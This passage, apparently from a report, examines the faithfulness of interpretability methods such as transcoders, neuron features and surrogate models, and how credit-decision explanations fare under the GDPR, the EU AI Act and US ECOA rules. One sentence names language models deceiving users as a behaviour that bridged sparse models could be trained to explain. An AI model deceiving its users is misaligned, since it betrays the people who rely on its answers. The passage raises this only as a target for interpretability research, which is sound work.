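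Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they changed features in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, and developers should do the same.

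### Whether sparsity rewards the wrong circuit

The sparsity penalty may itself encourage unfaithful graphs. One feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than several features that each write to one, so training favours skipping steps that the original model performs.

A small network with four yes-or-no inputs and two layers shows the problem. The first layer computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and whether exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The second outputs yes if both results are true. A faithful transcoder would have three active features whenever the output is yes, one for each intermediate result and one for the final output. But a cross-layer transcoder can instead use a lookup table, in which a single first-layer feature detects the whole combination of inputs and writes all three results to the right layers.

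Suppose that writing one result gives a value of 1 inside the tanh. Three separate features then have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1), or 2.28. The penalty measures the combined length of everything a feature writes, so the lookup table's single feature has a penalty of only tanh(√3), or 0.94. Both versions reproduce the output of both layers perfectly, so the lower penalty makes training favor the lookup table. Its graph leads straight from the inputs to the answer, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network never uses the intermediate results.

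One reply is that merging steps is the purpose of the method, since models often repeat and amplify the same concept over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version combined in the first layer, making the graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that Copenhagen and Denmark features also activated each other in turn on this prompt, and that the cross-layer graph hides this exchange. The graph is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

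Lookup tables grow quickly. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, there are about a million combinations, and no transcoder could store a feature for every possible sentence. This limits the shortcut to patterns common enough to justify a feature. For those patterns the incentive remains, because the penalty applies only to active features, however many are stored.

Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text, and on the output of every layer instead of only the last, will keep the transcoder close to the original. The small network shows that this is not guaranteed, because its lookup table matches every layer on every possible input. The table would predict the network's answers perfectly but give the wrong answer about whether the network calculates or recites from memory. Blocking an intermediate result in the original network would reveal the mistake, because the output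 would change when the graph implies that it should not.

Penalizing separately what a feature writes to each layer would raise the shortcut's penalty from 0.94 to 1.65, still below 2.28. Developers could also let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

### Features that are really neurons

Researchers train transcoders on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too muddled to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They searched 13 published transcoders for "neuron features", which are features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These are a minority of the features, but they account for about half or more of all feature activations in the later layers of most of the models.

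According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in the mid-2010s had already found neurons with a clear meaning in an older type of network. These neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths.

In the new comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, about 50 per token, and counted a neuron's positive and negative values as separate features. These neurons alone were a poor replacement for the full MLP. With a trained linear map added to correct their output, they preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did. Transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more closely, which suggests that part of what they reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to preserve next-token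 probabilities, unlike a transcoder trained only to imitate the MLP's output.

Two further tests don't depend on that map. The first, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, measured how the output responds to small changes in the input. The transcoder's responses had a similarity of about 0.3 to those of the real MLP. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the other features together about 0.05.

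The second test repeated the training with a different random start. With a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both versions, and nearly half of those were neuron features. An explanation based on a feature that appeared in only one version may describe an accident of training, as may a lender's explanation if its additive model selects different pairs of features each time it is trained.

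Transcoder features capture some patterns that individual neurons do not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons are also interpretable mainly when they are highly active. At moderate activation, their meanings are more mixed than those of transcoder features.

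These results come from single-layer transcoders. The evidence for cross-layer transcoders is only preliminary and comes from two small models, in which the features that wrote most to other layers resembled individual neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that such features may not reflect the original computation, which fits the argument about the sparsity penalty. But the features could also be accurate, because a feature that correctly combines several neurons from different layers would not resemble any one of them.

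Neurons are a baseline worth trying first for developers. They are already part of the model, so they need no extra training and don't change with a random seed.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

All these methods need access to a model's internals. A customer who can use a model only through a company's interface lacks that access, and might instead study an open model that gives similar answers. Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of eleven models showed that models can give the same answers for different reasons. They also examined the internals of the open models.

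When someone removes a sentence from the prompt, the model's final internal state shifts from $z$ to $z'$. The effect on its confidence in a yes-or-no answer is

$$\Delta\ell=\|z-z'\|\;\|v\|\;\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the direction that separates yes from no, and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the shift. A large shift has no effect on the answer if it is at right angles to $v$. For the same removed sentences, the sizes of the shifts agreed well between open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.84. The cosines had a median of only 0.20. Two models can thus react equally strongly to losing a sentence while their answers move by different amounts or in opposite directions.

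Removing single words made the mismatch worse. The median $r^2$ for the effects of removal fell from 0.45 to 0.17, while agreement on the answers barely changed. Neither matching answers nor similar internal measurements therefore guarantee similar reasons.

The comparison is less bleak once it holds the correct answer fixed, as the medians over all pairs of models show.

| Questions included | Median $r^2$, answers | Median $r^2$, effects of removing a sentence |
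|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The gap nearly disappears in the last two rows, mainly because agreement on the answers falls. Agreement on reasons stays at about 0.43, which is still low for using one model to explain another. For comparison, randomly shuffled effects gave 0.175, and repeated runs of the same model gave at least 0.91.

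An open model can still be useful in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. Where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen's guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. For the other two-thirds of the prompts, Qwen's guess was right 47% of the time. Selecting cases where Qwen was confident of its answer did not improve accuracy.

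The study covers only tasks with a few fixed answers. Free-form text, which is most of what people use these models for, would need a different measure. The study also needed the closed models' probabilities for their top answers. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide these, so outsiders can't run this check on them.

### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also combine the two routes. They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with small learned bridges, one before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

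Training adds two kinds of penalty to the usual loss for predicting text. The first penalizes errors in translating between the dense and sparse models, in either direction. The second applies to hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, and penalizes differences between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense one at every stage, not just in its final output.

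The sparse model is built like a constrained model but serves as a surrogate, since the dense model still produces the output that people use. Its readable circuits describe the dense model only as far as the bridges between the two models are accurate.

To test this, the researchers found the channel in the bridged sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, set the sparse channel to its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second task, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of producing a colon rose less steeply.

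These are two hand-picked examples on a dense model with four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The examples also test only part of the claim. The dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way the bridge can reach, but the model may use that information differently from the sparse circuit.

A bridged copy of an entire frontier model would be as impractical as a sparse frontier model. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as refusing requests or deceiving users, where a partial account of a dense model might still be worth producing.

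## Choosing a route for a given decision

Whether a partial account of a model is good enough depends on what people will use it for. Rudin would often reject one for decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment. She proposes banning the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

### Banning black boxes that have a readable equal

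Under this rule, a company that sells a black box would have to make sure that no equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin suggests that selling the black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. She wants a mandate because she doubts that companies will build readable models without one. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could get the same result from three published rules. It also loses nothing from mistakes, even if a typing error makes a prisoner serve extra years. Rudin suggests instead paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

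COMPAS has 130 or more inputs. If 1% of them are mistyped, about 73% of forms contain a mistake, and two identical people may get different bail decisions by chance. If one faulty form in twenty led to a different decision, about 3.6% of defendants would be affected, which could easily outweigh a black box's accuracy advantage of one or two percentage points on clean data. This is a reason to prefer shorter forms rather than readable models, since an additive model with 130 hand-typed inputs would have the same problem. A lender that receives its data electronically from a credit bureau would have far fewer such errors.

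The rule also depends on what counts as performing equally well. A strict reading would permit any black box that performs even slightly better than the readable model, and the best black boxes now lead on most benchmark data sets. A regulator would therefore have to set a margin, as a developer does before comparing two models. Someone would also have to look for the readable model, and a vendor has little reason to look hard. The rule would not stop anyone from using a large language model for a task that no readable model can do.

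Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Vendors would then have to try building a readable model, and buyers could judge whether the difference in accuracy was worth paying for. A vendor could still make a poor attempt, but would risk criticism if someone else did better. Rudin warns that her stronger proposal, if applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help people.

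### Giving up some accuracy openly

Rudin's rule doesn't cover cases where the readable model is clearly less accurate. She has not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, expect such cases in medicine and elsewhere. They want developers to decide openly how much accuracy to give up for a readable model. They reject keeping the black box and adding a surrogate, which only appears to avoid the choice. They call surrogate explanations "insincere-by-design" because the reasons come from a model that did not make the decision.

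A surrogate is like someone who explains a judge's parole decisions by finding a pattern that fits them. Lacking a high-school equivalency diploma might fit a refusal, and so might wearing a blue T-shirt. We dismiss the T-shirt only because we already know judges shouldn't care about it. The diploma sounds sensible, so a prisoner might spend a year earning one, although it may have influenced the judge no more than the T-shirt did.

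The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield disagrees that explanations must give the actual reasons. In her view, a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate justification consistent with the data, such as a low income or a short work history, whether or not that fact caused the black box's decision.

Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the distance between them has grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the follower won't expect the leader to slow down, and they may crash. An applicant is in a similar position if the bank cites her income when the model mainly used her debts. She may earn more, apply again and be refused again.

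Acceptable reasons can also hide a pattern of unacceptable ones. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences for black defendants by their lack of remorse, but never applies that standard to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own. Courts tolerate this risk in human judges partly because people often don't know their own motives and so can't be expected to disclose them. That excuse doesn't apply to a readable model, because its developer can state exactly which facts produced the result.

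This is a strong argument against using surrogates to give people reasons for decisions about them, but a weaker one against a regulator using a surrogate to limit what a model may do across all applicants.

### A regulator and a lender with different aims

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse that use with an economic model. A lender wants to predict repayment accurately. A regulator also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of racial groups or losses in a recession, but can't take in the lender's complete model. The regulator can either allow only simple models, which it can fully control, or proceed as follows.

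1. The regulator chooses a few variables, such as past defaults and credit limits.
2. It specifies the weights that these variables must have in a linear surrogate fitted to the lender's model.
3. The lender trains the most accurate model it can, of any complexity, whose surrogate has those weights.

The lender's best response is

$$f(x)=\underbrace{x_S^\top\beta^{R}}_{\text{set by the regulator}}+\underbrace{r^{L}(x)}_{\text{set by the lender}}$$

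where $x_S$ contains the chosen variables (and a constant), $\beta^R$ the required weights, and $r^L$ everything in the lender's preferred model that the surrogate doesn't capture.

A made-up example, adapted from one in the paper, shows when this works better than a ban. Let *a* be +1 for applicants with a past default and −1 for others, and let *b* be +1 for those with a home-equity line, which lets them borrow against their house, and −1 for others. The two are independent and each applies to half the applicants. The lender's best estimate of the chance of repayment, in per cent, is

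$$80-10a+3b+4ab$$

The regulator worries that people with home-equity lines will default in a recession. It wants the weight on *b* to be 0 instead of 3 in a mild conflict, and −3 in a severe one. The table gives the average squared distance between the lender's model and the one the regulator wants.

| Policy | Mild conflict | Severe conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only a simple model that uses past default | 16 | 25 |
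| Allow any model, but fix the surrogate's weight on past default | 9 | 36 |
| Allow any model, but fix the surrogate's weight on home-equity lines | 0 | 0 |

The simple model omits the combined effect of the two features, which adds 4², or 16, to the regulator's loss. In the severe case, it also omits the −3 that the regulator wants. Fixing the weight on past default leaves the lender free to set the weight on *b* at 3. The regulator's loss is then 3², or 9, in the mild case and 6², or 36, in the severe case, where a ban would be better.

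In general, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^{L}-f^{R}-x_S^\top\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^{R}-x_T^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

$f^L$ and $f^R$ are the lender's and the regulator's preferred predictions, *S* is the set of variables in the surrogate, and *T* is the set in the simple model. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the surrogate misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't express. A ban is therefore inefficient when the disagreement is limited and the best model is complex. In their 2024 revision, Blattner and colleagues state the second condition as a requirement that complex models perform sufficiently better than simple ones.

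The inequality also explains why the third policy works best. Most surrogates are designed to preserve as much information as possible about the model overall. In the example, that means reporting past default, which has the largest effect but on which the two sides already agree. A targeted surrogate instead reports the variables that best predict the disagreement, though it may have lower fidelity to the model as a whole. If the regulator wants to reduce a gap between racial groups, the best variables to report are those that predict group membership rather than repayment.

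### What happened with credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and each surrogate also used five. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gap in the table is the approval rate of the majority minus that of racial and ethnic minorities.

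| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general surrogate | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted surrogate | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted surrogate, the approval gap almost disappeared and the predictions were still better than either simple model's. The general surrogate relied mostly on past delinquency and debt collection, while the targeted one included the average credit limit and whether people paid off their cards. But the near-zero gap depends on the 85% cut-off. The groups' average predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 points under the targeted surrogate, compared with 3.5 under the regulator's simple model.

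The comparison is also unfair to readable models. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees. About 85% of the lender's loss from using the simple model came from cutting 518 variables to five, and only 15% from giving up the trees. A commercial credit score, used as the only input, had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted surrogate. The study did not include an EBM or an optimised point score. The results show that lenders do worse when limited to five linear terms, but not that they do worse with readable models in general.

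In a second test, the regulator cared only about errors in a recession. The targeted surrogate's error was 0.1555, only slightly below the general surrogate's 0.1564, and both beat the best simple model's 0.1752. Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides gain from complex models, but the lender gains only if the alternative is a simple model that the regulator dictates. With the study's weights of 80% on normal times and 20% on a recession, the lender's error is 0.131 under the targeted surrogate and 0.123 with the simple model it would choose for itself.

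The theory also assumes that the lender cares only about squared prediction error, and so has no wish to hide anything in the part of the model it controls. It assumes that the regulator knows the distribution of the data as well as the lender does, can work out its own ideal model to set the weights, and aims to minimize squared distance from that ideal. Most important in practice, the regulator has to know what the conflict is, because a surrogate that targets racial gaps may miss a lender that treats older borrowers badly.

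Even if all the assumptions hold, the surrogate does not explain why an applicant was refused. A regulator can accept Babic and Cohen's argument about individual explanations and still use a targeted surrogate to restrict a lender's model.

### When the model has to stay secret

A lender may choose a black box because it fears rivals would copy a readable model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a way to explain each refusal without publishing the model. Each model is a set of rules, and an applicant who matches any one rule is refused.

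Suppose one of a lender's rules is to refuse everyone with an income below $5,000. An applicant given that rule as a reason learns how the lender treats everyone with such an income. The method therefore adds a few other facts about the applicant, up to three in the main tests, chosen so that few other people match them all. The reason might become "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under". This is true, since the lender refuses everyone who fits that description, but it reveals less about the rule.

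Zhong and colleagues used explanations alone to predict decisions on three credit data sets. On the FICO data, LIME's explanations wrongly implied refusal for 19.78% of the applicants whom the model approved. On the other two data sets, the rates were 15.71% and 3.33%. The new method's rate was necessarily zero on all three, because each explanation contains a complete rule. The test is harsh on LIME because it applied LIME's conditions to everyone, while LIME describes a model only near one case. Still, an applicant could easily assume that a stated reason applies to everyone.

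The added facts can mislead too. A 20-year-old who gets the reason above may think she will qualify when she turns 21. Zhong and colleagues point out that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match a rule exactly. But the lender could use the same argument to justify adding "and wearing a blue T-shirt". The explanation fails Babic and Cohen's test because it doesn't tell her what to change. Zhong and colleagues say the method isn't meant to do that, since such advice would reveal which features the model uses.

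The method doesn't keep a model secret forever, because anyone who can send enough queries can copy any model. In simulated attacks of 2,000 queries, it usually slowed copying on the two larger data sets and made less difference on the smallest. The rules were right on 71.3% of the FICO test cases, compared with 73.0% for boosted trees, and did at least as well as the trees on the other two data sets. A lender that can accept accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower doesn't need a black box to protect its model from rivals, and could still show the complete rules to a regulator in confidence.

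### One lender's choice

Suppose a lender decides 20,000 car loan applications a year and refuses 5,000. It has tested an additive model with 25 curves against boosted trees, which would need a surrogate to supply reasons for refusals. All figures here are invented.

The lender set two limits before the test. First, the surrogate must agree with the black box on at least 85% of refusals in every group of applicants. Second, the lender will give up as much as $30 per refused applicant, or $150,000 a year, to give reasons that come from the model that made the decision. It chose that amount because a refusal may leave someone without the car they need to get to work. For a model that decides who receives an advertising letter, the amount might be zero.

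The surrogate passes the first limit. It agrees with the black box on 87% of the 1,000 refusals in one group and 97% of the other 4,000. Loan officers would have to decide the remaining 250 cases a year by hand. The table compares the black box with the additive model.

| | Difference if the lender uses the black box | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30 fewer missed defaults at $4,000 each, 40 fewer wrongful refusals at $1,000 each | +$160,000 |
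| Secrecy | Rivals would find the model harder to copy | +$20,000 |
| Fidelity | 250 decisions by hand at $200 each | −$50,000 |
| Upkeep | A surrogate to refit and test whenever the model changes | −$40,000 |
| Total | | +$90,000 |

The black box is worth $90,000 more a year, or $18 per refused applicant. That is below the $30 limit, so the lender chooses the additive model.

A small change in accuracy would reverse the choice. If the black box avoided 46 missed defaults instead of 30, its advantage would rise to $154,000 and the lender would choose it. The additional 16 loans are fewer than one in a thousand applications, so the lender should check how precisely its test measured the difference between the models. If that difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 missed defaults, the lender can't tell from the test which model to choose.

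The other figures would have to change much more to reverse the choice. Even a surrogate that never disagreed with the black box would raise the total only to $140,000. Secrecy would have to be worth more than $80,000 a year instead of $20,000. Lower stakes could also reverse the choice, if the lender were willing to give up less than $18 per refusal. But if agreement in the smaller group fell to 84%, the lender would have to reject the surrogate no matter how accurate the black box was.

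Before choosing a model, the lender should look at the 30 borrowers whose defaults only the black box predicted. If most of them had both high debt and a new job, adding one term for that pair of features might let the additive model predict their defaults too.

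## What the law asks an explanation to contain

The lender in that example decided for itself how much true reasons were worth, but a lender has less freedom where the law gives refused applicants a right to reasons. The most relevant laws for lenders in Europe and the United States are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, and the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) with its implementing rule, Regulation B. None of them requires a particular type of model.

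| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The person affected, on request | The logic of an automated decision and its consequences for that person |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The supplier of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it and the staff who oversee it | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its outputs |
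| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected, on request | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons |

### The logic of an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. To contest it, they need to know how it was made, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define that phrase. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions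 an explanation of the individual decision, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether anyone had a right to one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the check. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice. The agency could owe an explanation even though it was the operator that refused the contract, because the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an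 automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

The Court said the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

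A point score is also a formula, but it would probably meet this standard because a customer can read a three-line table with her own points marked on it. The complete curves of an additive model with 25 features probably would not, though a list of what each feature added to her score might. A surrogate is harder to defend because the agency did not apply the surrogate's principles to anyone.

But the Court's suggestion requires neither kind of model. The agency can change one fact about CK, run its black box again and report the new result, which is true of the model that made the decision. The weakness is that the agency chooses which changes to report. It could list several that CK cannot make and leave out the one that would help her.

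Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret, but the judgment prevents them from deciding this for themselves. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes how a dispute over secrets can go to closed proceedings. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* emphasises that the Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A company therefore gains little by calling its model secret if it can't explain the model to anyone.

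### The AI Act's three articles and their dates

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 13 requires the supplier to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer" in the Act) to interpret its outputs. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The supplier must describe any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so a black box with no surrogate could comply. A global surrogate can help the deployer interpret outputs, provided the instructions state its fidelity and the inputs for which it holds. A bank's staff, for example, want to know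 how the system generally behaves, and they can allow for a known error rate.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. A constrained model lets a loan officer see when a term makes no sense for the applicant. With a surrogate, the officer can at least review the cases where it disagrees with the original model. But an explanation can also increase misplaced trust. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which participants often misread explanations or relied on them too heavily.

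Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and she believes the decision seriously harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Neither a constrained model nor a surrogate can explain the system's role, because a model contains no information about whether, for example, a loan officer ever overrides it. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right. It therefore matters most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such decisions.

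These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The later dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. This includes Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2.

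Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is less certain because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the list of high-risk uses is already in the Act and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Until a court or regulator settles this, it is safer for a lender to be ready to answer requests for explanations. Applicants may not know to make them, because Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them, is in Section 3 and was postponed.

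The Act's high-risk rules also generally exempt a private company's system that was in use before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte report that this cut-off date moved too. A lender that starts using a black-box model in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might therefore avoid these duties for years, though not those under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

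In the United States, a lender that refuses an application or closes an account must give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or tell her how to get them. Congress added this duty to ECOA in 1976 because lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons and rules out vague ones, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretations published with it, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must name the real factor even when the connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. These rules fit the view of Babic and Cohen better than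 that of Hadfield, who thinks any legitimate justification consistent with the data is enough. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so she may learn little even from an accurate notice.

A lender that buys a score from someone else must still give its own reasons for refusing credit. A separate law requires lenders to disclose the main factors that lowered a credit score they used, usually up to four, but this list doesn't replace those reasons.

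The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* applied these rules to black-box models. It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that lenders who use post hoc explanations must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. A second circular, from 2023, concerned lenders who tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. In one of its examples, reported in American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of particular purchases can't just give "purchasing history" as the reason.

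The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It explained that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center observes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice does not dispute the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The circulars relied on rules in ECOA, Regulation B and its official interpretations, which remain in force. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but the bureau has withdrawn its statement that complexity is no excuse, and lenders face less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

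Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, claims that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the subject in May 2026. The bureau has not confirmed the claim, and his description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. A lender should find Circular 2026-03 itself before relying on his account.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important removes liability for lending practices that appear neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that advocacy groups have sued to overturn the amendments, which remain in effect for now. Refusal notices are a poor substitute for the removed rule because each covers only one applicant.

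### One refusal, two notices

The earlier point score for loans gives two points for a late payment, two for using more than 80% of the available credit and one for an account less than two years old. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%, which means a score of three or more. An applicant has one late payment, uses 60% of her credit and opened her account a year ago. She has also applied for credit three times in the past six months, which doesn't affect her score.

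A second lender buys a black box from a vendor that doesn't disclose its inputs. The model uses recent applications and ignores the age of the account. The lender has no data on recent applications, so it fits a surrogate using the facts it does have. People with new accounts have usually applied for credit several times. The two facts go together for 960 of every 1,000 of this lender's applicants, although the lender can't see this. The best surrogate is identical to the first lender's point score.

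| | First lender's point score | Second lender's black box | Surrogate for the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 80% of credit used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Account less than two years old | 1 | not used | 1 |
| Three or more recent applications | not used | 1 | not used |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Decision | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Both lenders send her the same notice:

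> We refused your application for these principal reasons: a late payment on your record, and an account less than two years old.

The notice is entirely true if it comes from the first lender. If she waits a year, her account will no longer count a point against her, her risk will fall to 27%, and the lender will approve her. If the notice comes from the second lender, its second reason is false and it omits a real one. That lender will refuse her again if she waits a year but keeps applying for credit elsewhere. It would approve her within six months if she stopped applying, but she can't learn this from the notice. The second lender's notice breaks the official interpretations twice, because it names a factor that the model did not score and leaves out one that was decisive.

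The usual fidelity tests would not reveal this. The surrogate gives exactly the same risk as the black box for this applicant and for at least 96% of the others, so withholding explanations when the two models disagree wouldn't help either. The lender can catch the false reason by changing the corresponding input to the black box. If it changes her account's age to three years, the surrogate's risk estimate drops to 27% but the black box's stays at 50%. To find the missing reason, the lender would have to change every input that the black box uses, which requires the vendor's cooperation.

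A lender that can change every input may not need a surrogate, because it can get reasons directly from the black box. It should compare risks and not just decisions. An applicant with a late payment, a new account and 90% of her credit used gets five points on the first lender's score. Removing any one of these facts leaves at least three points, still enough for a refusal, so comparing only decisions would reveal no reason for it. SHAP also queries the black box directly, but the lender would need the version that treats features as independent, since the other version could produce the age of the account as a reason.

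Even with a point score, the lender has to decide which reasons are the main ones. The official interpretations accept more than one method, so the lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose 10% of all applicants have a late payment and 40% have a new account. Compared with the average applicant, she has 1.8 more points for the late payment and 0.6 more for the new account, so the late payment is the main reason. Applicants who only just passed have two points, so none of them can have a new account. If half of them have a late payment, she has one more point than their average for each fact, and the two reasons rank equally. Both rankings are true of the score, but the second lender cannot claim the same accuracy for its notice.

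Zhong and colleagues keep a model secret by adding unnecessary conditions to the reasons given to applicants, which would cause a similar problem in America. "Income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under" may be true of the applicant, but if the rule uses only income, the notice names a factor that the lender never scored. Since ECOA also restricts discrimination by age, the notice would wrongly suggest that the lender had a legally suspect reason for its decision.

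### Rules that useless explanations can meet

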